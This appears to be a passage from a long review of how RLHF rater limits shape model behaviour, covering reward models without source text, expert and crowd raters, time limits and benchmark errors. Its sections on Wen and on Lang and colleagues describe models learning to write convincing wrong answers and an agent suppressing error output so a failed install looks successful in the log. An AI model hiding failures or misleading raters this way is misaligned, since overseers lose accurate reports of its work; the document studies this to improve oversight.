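They then fixed the reading task and reran it, giving both the language model and the reward model the full story. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because the original could not process texts that long. They also had the language model reason before choosing an answer, and instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original study.

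Another run kept the new language model and instructions but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the stories clearly mattered for accuracy. But even without them, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original pattern, and the newer model or the changed instructions must account for some of the difference. Chandna and colleagues did not separate the effects of those two changes. The run also removed the stories from both the language model and the reward model, so it does not show how much giving them to the reward model alone would help.

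The critics acknowledge a larger gap in their rerun, which is that it included no human raters. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers were still wrong, and nobody measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. The critics also reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run used eight specialized processors for about three days.

The critics' post includes a reply from the original authors. They say that they built the flaws into the reward deliberately but did not intend the model to deceive human raters. They never instructed it to deceive or trained it on examples of deception. They left out the story to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long text, and developers who cannot afford long inputs commonly cut them short. They concede that where to draw the line between intended and unintended effects is debatable.

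This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of what a flawed reward can do, but a weaker one of the claim that the effect arises under a standard RLHF pipeline. A rater with three minutes can still look up a name or a quotation, and Wen and colleagues' raters had the passage in front of them. The critics add that earlier studies which withheld the text from judges gave them other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. They also complain that the paper never mentioned the missing text. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, so readers could not have worked out what each model received.

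The finding about people still holds. Raters who had the passage approved many more of the wrong answers after training than before, and no fault in the training code changes that. A language model trained on a reward that could not check its arguments learned to write arguments that also convinced readers who could check them. The programming result also stands for now, since nobody has rerun the experiment. However, the results no longer support a confident estimate of how large the effect would be in ordinary training. The contrast with models rewarded for correctness also supports a narrower conclusion. For the reading task, it compares a reward based on the right answer with one computed without access to the story, and an ordinary human rating falls somewhere in between.

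Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. A mathematical argument that does not depend on anyone's code also supports this claim.

### When part of the work is out of sight

A rater who has the whole passage but too little time could in principle find the error, but raters of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, may see only a log or a summary of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does in such cases. In the paper's theory, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the outcome according to that belief. The training algorithm treats the rating as if the rater had seen everything, so it ends up maximizing how good the work looks to the rater instead of how good it is.

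Their main theorem compares the behaviour that earns the best ratings with the behaviour that is actually best. Unless the two coincide, training for ratings must produce at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the work by more than they would if the agent behaved in the best way, which makes the work look better. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the work by less, but only because the agent has sacrificed real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

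The proof compares the behaviour that earns the highest ratings with the behaviour that is actually best. The first looks better but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and actual quality must be larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can grow only if overestimates increase or underestimates shrink. When answers are either right or wrong and raters either approve or reject them, an overestimate is a false positive.

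In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a second package, CUDA, which may fail. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that suppresses error messages. If the installation fails, the log that the rater reads then looks exactly as it would if the agent had installed the drivers and stopped.

Lang and colleagues assign a value to each outcome. Installing both packages is worth 11 points, and installing only the drivers is worth 1. A failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a concealed failure is worth −4 − r, where r is how much the rater minds concealment. Suppose r is 5, so a concealed failure is worth −9. A rater who sees only the drivers in the log, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a concealed failure, gives the log an average rating of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. An honest log of the failure gets −4, so concealing the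 error gets a higher rating, even though this rater strongly disapproves of concealment and is already somewhat suspicious.

Hiding errors scores higher than reporting them whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r), which is 50% in this case. In a small simulation with an artificial rater, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to reporting them exactly where the formula predicted.

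Making raters more suspicious can prevent deception but also lead to worse work. Suppose that CUDA has only a 20% chance of installing correctly. The best course is then to install only the drivers, for 1 point, because trying CUDA as well is worth −1 on average. But a rater whose suspicion is 60% gives the honest agent's short log an average rating of −5, because it looks like a concealed failure. Training then favours an agent that attempts the installation anyway and logs everything, which averages −1.

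This argument doesn't depend on the agent's aims. Lang and colleagues call the inflation "deceptive" because it systematically produces false beliefs that earn higher ratings, and an agent can do that without intending to deceive. If some installation attempts happened to suppress errors and raters scored those logs higher, selection alone would make the habit more common. An agent that did intend to persuade could arrive at the same command by reasoning about what the rater will see.

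The theory assumes an idealized setting with one rater whose values are fixed, unlimited comparisons, and training that finds the highest-rated behaviour exactly. It also assumes that the rater weighs up the possible explanations of a log and averages their values, which real people rarely do. Lang and colleagues regard these assumptions as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as the theory predicts. The theorem does not show how often the faults occur or how serious they are.

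It does show that more ratings of the same kind would not help, since the problem remains with unlimited data. Knowing what the rater can see sometimes helps. When Lang and colleagues gave the training algorithm a correct account of what the rater saw and believed, it found the best behaviour in three of four test cases in which standard RLHF had failed. But sometimes the ratings don't contain the missing information. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of ratings of that log can reveal how much the rater would mind the suppression. Someone has to look at what the agent did. One option the researchers mention is to combine many cheap ratings of the log with a few expensive ones from raters who can see everything.

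## Raters with domain expertise

If a specialist notices errors twice as readily as a layperson, style counts half as much relative to correctness in the specialist's ratings, even if confident prose appeals to both equally. It is harder to establish whether real specialists are that much better at noticing errors. There is reasonable evidence that they look for different things than crowd workers do and give less credit for length and references, but few studies have counted how many errors they catch. One of those studies hid known errors among ordinary claims and found that specialists missed a large share of them, even in their own fields.

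### What a specialist can check from memory

Someone asks on a web forum whether the body absorbs all blood clots, and one answer implies that blood thinners dissolve them. This sounds plausible, and a layperson would have to look it up, but a biologist knows it's wrong and marks the answer down.

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) is old for this area of research, but it is unusual in recording why people preferred one answer to another. The researchers hired one to three specialists in each of seven fields, from law to physics, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. The specialists compared pairs of answers, some written by people and some by GPT-3, and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice. The researchers then read 50 of these explanations alongside 50 by crowd workers who had rated answers for WebGPT,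 an early OpenAI system that drew on web pages.

Specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 explanations, while crowd workers did so in 20. The crowd workers could see source documents and mostly checked whether a statement appeared in them, which left much of an answer unchecked. Specialists can check any sentence against what they already know.

Specialists were also more likely to choose an answer because it was complete, which decided 12 of their choices and 6 of the crowd workers'. A rater can notice an omission only by knowing what the answer should have included. When two answers explained why men go bald on top, a specialist preferred the one that gave more causes, but added that both had left out the main one, genetics. The extra cause in the preferred answer was sun exposure, which the specialist's comment did not support. A rater who values completeness can therefore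 reward an answer for adding a doubtful claim.

Crowd workers more often based their decisions on qualities they could judge without knowing the subject, such as concision or specific details. But ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally common in each. Expertise seems to have made raters more attentive to correctness, but they still favored clear writing.

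These counts are only suggestive. The two groups judged different questions, and the crowd workers' explanations were optional and about a third as long, which left less room to mention anything. Xu and colleagues' counts also measure what people said they had considered, not whether their objections were right.

Specialists in the same field didn't always agree either. Their agreement was 0.65 in history but only 0.40 in economics, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to specialists weighing the same qualities differently, and don't see it as a sign that one of them was wrong. If so, Coyne's advice to rate each quality separately applies to specialists too.

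### How researchers vote

Votes on scientific questions give a more direct estimate of the style weight. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the site that produced the larger of the two sets of votes Hou and colleagues analysed. Two models receive the same passages from published papers and write answers with citations, and the user votes for the better answer. The first voters were researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications each. The site has now collected more than 20,000 votes.

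The table sets SciArena's coefficients beside those from Search Arena, whose voters were members of the public.

| Feature | SciArena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.141 | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.039 | 0.209 |
| Citations that support the claim | +0.155 | +0.29 |
| Citations that don't support it | −0.154 (irrelevant or contradicting) | +0.27 (irrelevant only) |

On SciArena, an answer one unit longer than an equally good rival wins about 54% of votes, while one with a one-unit lead in the number of citations wins only 51%. The biggest difference from Search Arena is in the last row. On SciArena, answers lost votes when their citations failed to support them. We would expect this if researchers had opened the papers or already knew what was in them.

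But expertise is only one of several differences between the two sites. Zhao and colleagues told the models to write plain text and had another model remove any remaining formatting, so SciArena's voters never saw the headings and bold type that can make a long answer look thorough. The first 102 researchers also had an hour of training before they voted, which may have made them more careful about citations regardless of their expertise.

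The questions also differ, and that alone can produce a drop of this size without any change in expertise. For factual lookups on Search Arena, the length coefficient was only 0.16, close to the researchers' 0.141. The difference in questions probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because few SciArena questions were simple lookups. About a third asked for an explanation of a concept and a quarter asked about the state of the art, and extra length ought to be useful in both.

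The citation figures also need some care, because an AI model decided which citations supported the answer and sorted them into only two groups. A citation that left one group had to enter the other, which may be why the two coefficients are nearly equal and opposite. They are probably closer to one finding than to two. Hou and colleagues also found no reliable effect of length in SciArena votes once they held other features constant, so 0.141 is not a fixed property of researchers.

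SciArena's voters were consistent. When researchers judged the same pair of answers again after two weeks or more, they made the same choice 94% of the time, and a second researcher from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. But a stable bias could also produce consistent votes, and none of these votes came with an independent check of whether the answer was true. The votes suggest that specialists give less weight to length and citations, but they don't show how many errors specialists miss.

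### When the explanation is wrong

Raters face a harder task when a model argues well for a wrong conclusion. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians in this situation. This is a different team from the one that studied long answers. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The laypeople saw 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An AI system offered a diagnosis for each photograph, ten of them right and two wrong. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the system's confidence in it. Others also got a heat map, a set of similar photographs, or a short written explanation. The researchers had a language model write the explanations and told it which diagnosis to justify, even when that diagnosis was wrong.

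On their own, laypeople were right 69.7% of the time. A correct AI diagnosis raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when shown alone and by 13.4 with a written explanation. An incorrect diagnosis lowered it by 14.6 points alone and by 21.1 with an explanation. Laypeople over-relied on the AI, and the explanations made this worse. The explanations rarely contained anything made up. Most applied real medical criteria to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma and explained that the mole's two halves did not match.

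Physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI advice had no significant effect on their accuracy, with or without an explanation. Columbia DBMI's news article *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading sharply with clinical training.

The apparent drop from 21 points to roughly zero overstates the effect of medical training, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without help, they named the right condition only 11.5% of the time. If that figure also held for the photographs the AI got wrong, physicians who always followed the AI would have lost just 11.5 points. Xu and colleagues also warn that the two tasks are not directly comparable.

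They therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted participants as deferential if they were correct only on photographs the AI also got right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13). It was 7.3 percentage points lower among people who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less. The difference between physicians and students is a fairer estimate of the modest benefit of further clinical training.

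Even this measure doesn't fully separate deference from lack of knowledge. Each participant saw only two or three photographs that the AI got wrong, and someone who ignored the AI and misdiagnosed those photographs unaided would still count as deferential. Physicians may have scored better partly because they knew more dermatology, even if they were no harder to persuade. The distinction may not matter much for rating, since the rater approves fewer wrong answers either way, but it would matter if a model produced more persuasive arguments than these.

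Half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. Among physicians who got written explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the deferential share by 19 points. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports lead author Orson Xu's account that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. A physician who reads the explanation first may lose some of that advantage.

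Raters are almost always in this weaker position, because their job begins with reading the model's answer. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, and a developer could likewise ask specialists to write a short answer of their own before they read the model's. That would be practical for a diagnosis or a dose, but much less so for a ten-page report. The evidence for it is also mixed, since final accuracy in the study was about the same whether clinicians made their diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's.

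None of this separates the polish of an explanation from its content. *Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment that would. It varies only how fluently an AI system's advice is written, keeping the same analysis and the same deliberate logical error, to test whether more fluent writing makes experts less likely to spot the error. The paper gives the design and expected contributions, but no results.

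### Specialists and hidden errors

Measuring how many errors specialists catch requires knowing where the errors are. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) met this requirement for deep research reports, which are long literature reviews that AI systems compile by searching for sources and combining them.

The specialists were PhD students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each had published as first author in the area they were to check. They wrote six research questions, received an AI report on each, and kept the three reports they felt most confident checking. They then judged around 40 claims per report. They knew that full pay depended on passing a hidden test.

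A quarter of the claims were known-answer items. The main test set had 143 of these, 120 false and 23 true. To make a false one, Huang and colleagues took a real sentence from a report and inserted an error of a kind that AI systems commonly make. In a passage on antibiotic resistance, they swapped the names of two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding. In another, they changed about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In a third, they changed persistence from one of the factors that predict language learners' listening scores to the primary one. This method let people outside the field write the test, since they only had to confirm that their change had introduced an error. The true items were narrow claims with a citation, and both an AI model and a person checked that the source supported them.

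Without AI assistance, the specialists judged 87 of these 143 claims correctly (60.8%), although they reported high confidence. Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because only 23 of the claims were true. This also means that the specialists wrongly rejected at most 23 claims, so at least 33 of their 56 mistakes were accepting false ones. They therefore accepted between 28% and 47% of the false claims.

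Huang and colleagues then added an AI checker that searched the literature and gave its own verdict on each claim. Where the two verdicts differed, the specialist saw the checker's evidence and decided whether to revise their own verdict. The specialists knew that either they or the checker could be wrong, but not how good the checker was. The paper's "four rounds" are the first round without AI and three rounds with it, each using a stronger checker.

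| Round | AI checker | Known-answer claims judged correctly | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 87 of 143 (60.8%) | 65.5% |
| 2 | General search agent using GPT-4.1 | 115 (80.4%) | 21.1% |
| 3 | Purpose-built checker using GPT-4.1 | 122 (85.3%) | 7.7% |
| 4 | Purpose-built checker using GPT-5 | 130 (90.9%) | 5.7% |

The breakdown of the specialists' decisions, whose totals match those of the second round, suggests that they weighed the checker's verdicts rather than simply deferring to them. Specialists changed their verdict on 32 of the 40 claims where they had been wrong and the checker was right, and kept it on 19 of the 23 where they had been right and the checker was wrong. The specialists and the checker together scored higher than the checker would have alone (104) or the specialists had alone (87). Judging a dispute with the evidence laid out seems to be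 much easier than finding the error unaided.

The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% doesn't show how much expertise contributed. No laypeople judged the same disputes, and no specialists looked again without a checker, so extra time and repeated exposure may account for part of the gain. When Huang and colleagues had AI models settle the disputes between checkers, accuracy again exceeded either checker's alone. It made little difference whether a stronger model judged a weaker one's work or the reverse. They conclude that the available evidence limited the result more than the judge's skill did, which implies that a capable non-specialist might have gained a good deal from the same procedure.

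The mix of claims also inflates the scores in the later rounds. Because 84% of the test items were false, specialists would have scored higher just by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at telling true claims from false ones. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set, where nobody had planted errors, were unsupported, so the same suspicion would have led specialists to reject many good claims. A fairer test would report accuracy on true and false items separately.

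The planted errors seem to be real errors. About a month later, Huang and colleagues showed the specialists how they had made each item, and the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. Since they could recognize nearly all of the errors once these were pointed out, they probably missed them in the first round more because they lacked the attention or the right source to find them than because they lacked the knowledge to understand them.

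### Narrow fields and shared gaps

People with doctorates have narrower expertise than their job titles suggest. In a pilot for DeepFact, Huang and colleagues found that annotators who specialized in reinforcement learning for language models were slower and made more errors when they checked a report on a neighbouring topic, how such models retrieve documents. They also found that professors often paid less attention to fine details than current PhD students did, and that people who had changed topics fell behind the literature. These are pilot observations without published error counts, but the SciArena researchers had a similar problem. When they reviewed a sample of 150 votes from the public, they had to set aside 17 because they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

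A developer who hires doctors or programmers without matching their specialties to the questions may therefore get only part of the benefit of expertise. A cardiologist may know little more about a rare skin condition than an educated layperson does, and may not realize it.

Hiring a second specialist doesn't reliably catch the first one's mistakes. In the same pilot, second annotators from a slightly different field often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. Specialists in the same field have often read the same textbooks, so they may share the same mistaken beliefs. On 16 of DeepFact's known-answer claims, both the specialist and the first AI checker were wrong, and the specialist's verdict stayed wrong every time. When both make the same mistake, there is no dispute to settle. Known-answer items can reveal these shared mistakes, but only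 the ones their writers thought of.

Training may also lose some of what a specialist knows. Suppose a specialist rejects the sentence with the two swapped papers and approves the original. The two sentences have the same length, tone and number of citations, so a reward model can learn to score them differently only if it has information about which paper reported which result. Without that information, it can do little more than memorize the example, and it will learn whatever stylistic differences separate approved answers from rejected ones elsewhere in the data. Expert ratings should help most when the reward model has the relevant knowledge or access to the sources.

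### What a specialist's verdict costs

Building DeepFact's full set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim across all the rounds. The specialists earned about $30 an hour on average, so each claim cost roughly $13. Hosking's crowd workers earned 60 pence for judging a pair of answers. One DeepFact claim therefore cost about as much as 16 crowd judgments, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

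The rating formula gives a rough estimate of which is the better purchase. In the earlier case, a crowd worker weighs style and correctness equally and the two are unrelated. Averaging 16 independent crowd ratings cuts the noise to a quarter, and best-of-16 selection then raises both correctness and style by 1.23 units. With a single rating from the specialist who is twice as sensitive to errors, selection raises correctness by 1.44 units and style by 0.72. The specialist gives the larger gain in correctness if they are at least 1.4 times as sensitive as a crowd worker, and inflates style less either way. If errors are so subtle that specialists miss nearly as many as crowd workers do, the crowd gives the larger gain in correctness for the same money.

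The waiting times that Lambert describes suggest that developers already want more specialists than they can easily get, so supply is a constraint as well as price. Developers can make better use of the specialists they have by choosing carefully what those specialists review. Huang and colleagues gave priority to claims that were central to a report's argument and to claims that an automatic checker doubted. They also used their records to estimate final accuracy if specialists had judged only a random sample of the disputes in each round. It would have fallen from 90.9% to 89.5% with three quarters of the disputes, and to 76.2% with a quarter, which is still well above what the specialists achieved unaided.

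## More time for each item

The specialists in DeepFact could understand most of the errors they missed, so they might have found those errors by looking longer or in the right place. More time lets a rater read the document an answer describes, run a program on more test cases, or look up a claim. It doesn't help if the rater wouldn't understand what they found, or has already decided that the answer is right.

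### How long raters get

Many checks take a minimum amount of time, so small increases may change little. At a typical 250 words a minute, the passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task take about 15 minutes to read, but the raters had three. Six minutes would have let them look up more names and quotations, but not read the whole passage. The programmers in the same experiment made more mistakes on the trained model's programs even though they spent slightly longer on them.

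Companies rarely publish their time limits, so most of the figures come from workers. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that contractors rating answers from Bard, Google's first chatbot, sometimes had as little as three minutes, and that their guidelines did not ask for a rigorous fact check. A September 2025 Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, reproduced in the blog post *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a rater of Google's later Gemini models whose time limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each.

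Reading two such responses in one task would take about four minutes. That would leave 26 minutes for checking under the old limit and 11 under the new one, so halving the limit would cut checking time by more than half.

Expert evaluation can be far slower. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on real work from 44 occupations. Professionals in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by models, and each comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first grading of a given task took 109 minutes, compared with 404 minutes for a professional to do the task from scratch. Each model needed nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all, which would take about 2,000 expert-hours at one hour per comparison.

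Even after an hour, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they judged the model's version better in 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the graders also considered format and style. But Patwardhan and colleagues had no independent record of which work was correct, so their figures show how much time careful grading takes but not how much that time improved accuracy.

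The cost also leads researchers to use cheaper judges. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which studies how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, used the same kind of tasks but replaced the professionals with an AI judge. Three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons, but this doesn't show that they would agree with an expert who had spent an hour on the files.

### Five minutes for an exam question

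Humanity's Last Exam shows what can get past reviewers who have only a few minutes. It is a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI models, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists. Each contributor supplied a question, an answer and a rationale for the answer. Much like raters, the reviewers read a confident explanation and decided whether to accept it.

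*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) accepted a question for human review only if several leading AI models got it wrong. About 13,000 questions passed this test and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. According to the instructions, each review would take an estimated three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to check a rationale in full if that would take more than five. Contributors had good reason to find questions that models failed, because the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

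One question was how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after opening in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, read the relevant US standard and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to vials, while an ampule must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found slides online that are easy to misread as supporting the one-hour limit. A reviewer doing a quick search might have found the slides and taken them as confirmation, but with 20 minutes could have read the standard itself.

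Longer searches do not settle every question. According to another official answer, observers have recorded adult snakeflies, a predatory insect, feeding on nectar. FutureHouse found no good evidence for this, but such an observation may be in a paper that no keyword search will find.

FutureHouse concluded that published evidence directly conflicted with 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports the same figure and says that the analysis combined human review with AI tools. The exam's makers later arrived at 18% for a different measure.

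| Figure | Questions covered | What counted as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| 29% ± 3.7 (FutureHouse) | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published evidence directly conflicts with the answer |
| 25% (Phan and colleagues) | A biology, chemistry and health subset | At least one expert reviewer disagrees |
| 18% (Phan and colleagues) | The same subset | Experts still disagree after a review with several reviewers and a reply from the question's author |
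| 15.4% (Phan and colleagues) | A sample of 300 from all subjects, after an earlier audit had removed or revised suspect questions | Experts disagree after the author's reply |

The gap between 29% and 18% comes mostly from a difference in methods. When a single dissenter was enough to flag a question, the makers' own figure rose to 25%, just below the range given by FutureHouse's margin of error. More than a quarter of the questions flagged this way passed the fuller review. Phan and colleagues report that in several cases one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. A reviewer who spends an hour without finding that source may reject a correct answer. But authors who defend their own questions may talk reviewers out of valid objections, so the 18% isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

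Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) then reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, combining expert reviews with repeated attempts by AI models to solve each question. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The flaws included ambiguous wording and formatting errors, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left uncertain should not all be counted as having wrong answers. The uncertain questions include cases where experts continued to disagree or where nobody available had the right specialty, so even this much longer review left more than a quarter of the exam unsettled.

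AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Errors in the exam therefore seem to explain many of the models' apparent mistakes. But Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when looking for these errors, which may have made the corrected answers more likely to match the models' answers.

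### Why the filter collected errors

Five-minute reviews explain why wrong answers got through, but there were so many to begin with because the first filter kept questions that AI models failed. A model nearly always "fails" a question whose official answer is wrong, since a correct response doesn't match it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% of the official answers are wrong. Models fail 95% of the questions with wrong answers and 20% of the others:

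- wrong official answer: 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 questions kept
- right official answer: 950 × 0.20 = 190 questions kept
- share of kept questions with a wrong answer: 47.5 / 237.5 = 20%

Although the contributors were wrong on only one question in twenty, one in five questions on the exam is wrong. Stronger models increase that share. If they fail only 5% of the sound questions, the filter keeps 47.5 of them, and half of the questions on the exam are wrong.

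To bring the share of wrong answers back down from 20% to 5%, reviewers must catch about four fifths of them without rejecting any right ones. A review that would have been good enough for the original submissions is therefore too weak for the selected ones. Raters face the same problem during RLHF because they see more and more of the kinds of mistakes that earlier raters missed. The time an item needs depends on how it was selected, so a time limit that worked in the first round of training may be too short by the fifth.

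### When the rater lacks the knowledge

In an older test, people without the right background achieved little even with half an hour per question. The test, GPQA (Rein and colleagues, 2023), has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from outside the relevant field averaged over 30 minutes per question, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Specialists who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after excluding questions they later identified as flawed.

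Skill, time and the web together thus raised scores about nine points above guessing, and expertise added at least another 31. Nobody reports how the non-experts would have done in three minutes, so we don't know how much of the nine points came from time. The question writers also tried to write questions that were hard to answer by searching the web, which makes this close to a worst case. The participants had to answer questions, not rate somebody else's answers. Rating may be easier, because an explanation gives the rater something to look up, or harder, because a good explanation for a wrong answer misleads the rater.

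Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task much closer to rating. They showed 2,784 crowd workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand, so they knew where the errors were.

The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confusing two digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, for example that it must cover the whole company. The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so the difficulty must have been in applying them rather than in finding them.

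The paper's results on time seem to contradict each other. Time spent had essentially no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04), and workers averaged 55 seconds both on tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. But when Beck and colleagues sorted workers into four groups by time spent and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, the slower groups were more accurate. They approved fewer wrong figures but rejected more correct ones.

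Both results can be true. A few people who left the page open while doing something else could hide a relationship in a simple correlation. Grouping reduces their influence, and the adjustments may also matter. The paper does not say which explanation is right. Even the more encouraging result has two weaknesses as evidence for longer time limits. First, four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so greater suspicion alone would have raised accuracy, as in DeepFact. Second, the researchers measured how long people took but did not assign the time. Careful people may have taken longer, and more time would not necessarily make other people more careful.

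The design of the task also affects how workers use their time. In one condition, workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong under this rule, which made approving a figure the quicker option. Paying by the item creates a similar temptation to choose the quicker option, whatever the official time limit.

### When the rater has already made up their mind

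To measure the effect of time, researchers have to assign it at random. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) randomly gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes for a task in which they acted as city councillors. A company had polluted the local water and offered to help clean it up if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay defending a decision. Some could ask an AI chatbot about the documents for all or part of the time.

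The essays earned points for making valid arguments, citing documents and assessing whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for made-up material, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |
| Final third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |

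People who started without the chatbot more than doubled their scores when they had more time. Those who had it from the start gained much less, even if they then lost it and had 20 minutes to work alone. They came up with almost no more arguments beyond the chatbot's own (0.28 more with early access and 0.07 more with continuous access, compared with 2.10 for those with no chatbot), and they reread the documents only a little more. They seem to have adopted the chatbot's view of the problem early and used the extra minutes to write it up.

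Raters always have the AI's text, and usually start with it, so this result is discouraging for longer time limits. However, after the essay, participants also judged whether eight statements about the documents were right or wrong, which is closer to rating than writing an essay is. With more time, people with continuous access improved from 50.3% to 59.4%, slightly more than people without a chatbot, who went from 50.0% to 57.9%. Having the AI's help from the start limited what people thought of for themselves, but did not stop them from using the time to learn the facts. These gains are small for triple the time, given that guessing would score 50%.

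Working alone has a drawback too, because essays written without the chatbot became more one-sided when people had 30 minutes, with more arguments for the writer's own position than against it. People who worked alone first and consulted the chatbot in the last ten minutes made about as many arguments and were less one-sided. For a rater, the equivalent would be to read the source before the model's answer. Ten minutes with the source beforehand may help more than ten minutes afterwards, although Zhi and colleagues did not test this on ratings.

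### What to do with a thousand hours

A developer with a fixed budget gets fewer ratings if each one takes longer. A thousand rater-hours is enough for 20,000 ratings at 3 minutes each, 2,000 at 30 minutes, or about 550 at the 109 minutes that GDPval's experts took on a new task.

The choice between ten quick ratings and one slow one depends mainly on how often a quick rater is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rater with 30 minutes judges a certain kind of answer correctly 80% of the time. The alternative is to take a majority vote of nine quick raters, leaving out the tenth to avoid ties. If the quick raters make their mistakes independently, the results are:

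| Chance that one quick rater is right | Chance that the majority of nine is right | Chance that one slow rater is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% | 80% |
| 40% | 27% | 80% |

The slow rating is the better purchase when a quick rater is right less than about 64% of the time. In the last row, adding quick raters makes the result worse. Real raters also share biases, so their majority is less reliable than in the table.

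Developers usually spread their ratings over many prompts instead of collecting nine for the same pair. Random errors largely cancel this way too, and 20,000 quick ratings can cover ten times as many situations as 2,000 slow ones. The larger set is probably better for judging tone, clarity or obvious failures to follow instructions, because a reader can see most of what matters in three minutes.

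Slow ratings are worth paying for when a rater could find an answer's errors but needs more time than the quick limit allows. Examples include a summary of a long report, a program that fails only on unusual inputs, and a claim about a dosage rule in a standard that takes 20 minutes to read. Slow ratings are also worthwhile when one verdict will affect many others, as with an exam question that developers will use to compare models for years. If the rater couldn't understand the evidence even with half an hour, as with most GPQA questions, the developer should spend the money on a specialist instead.

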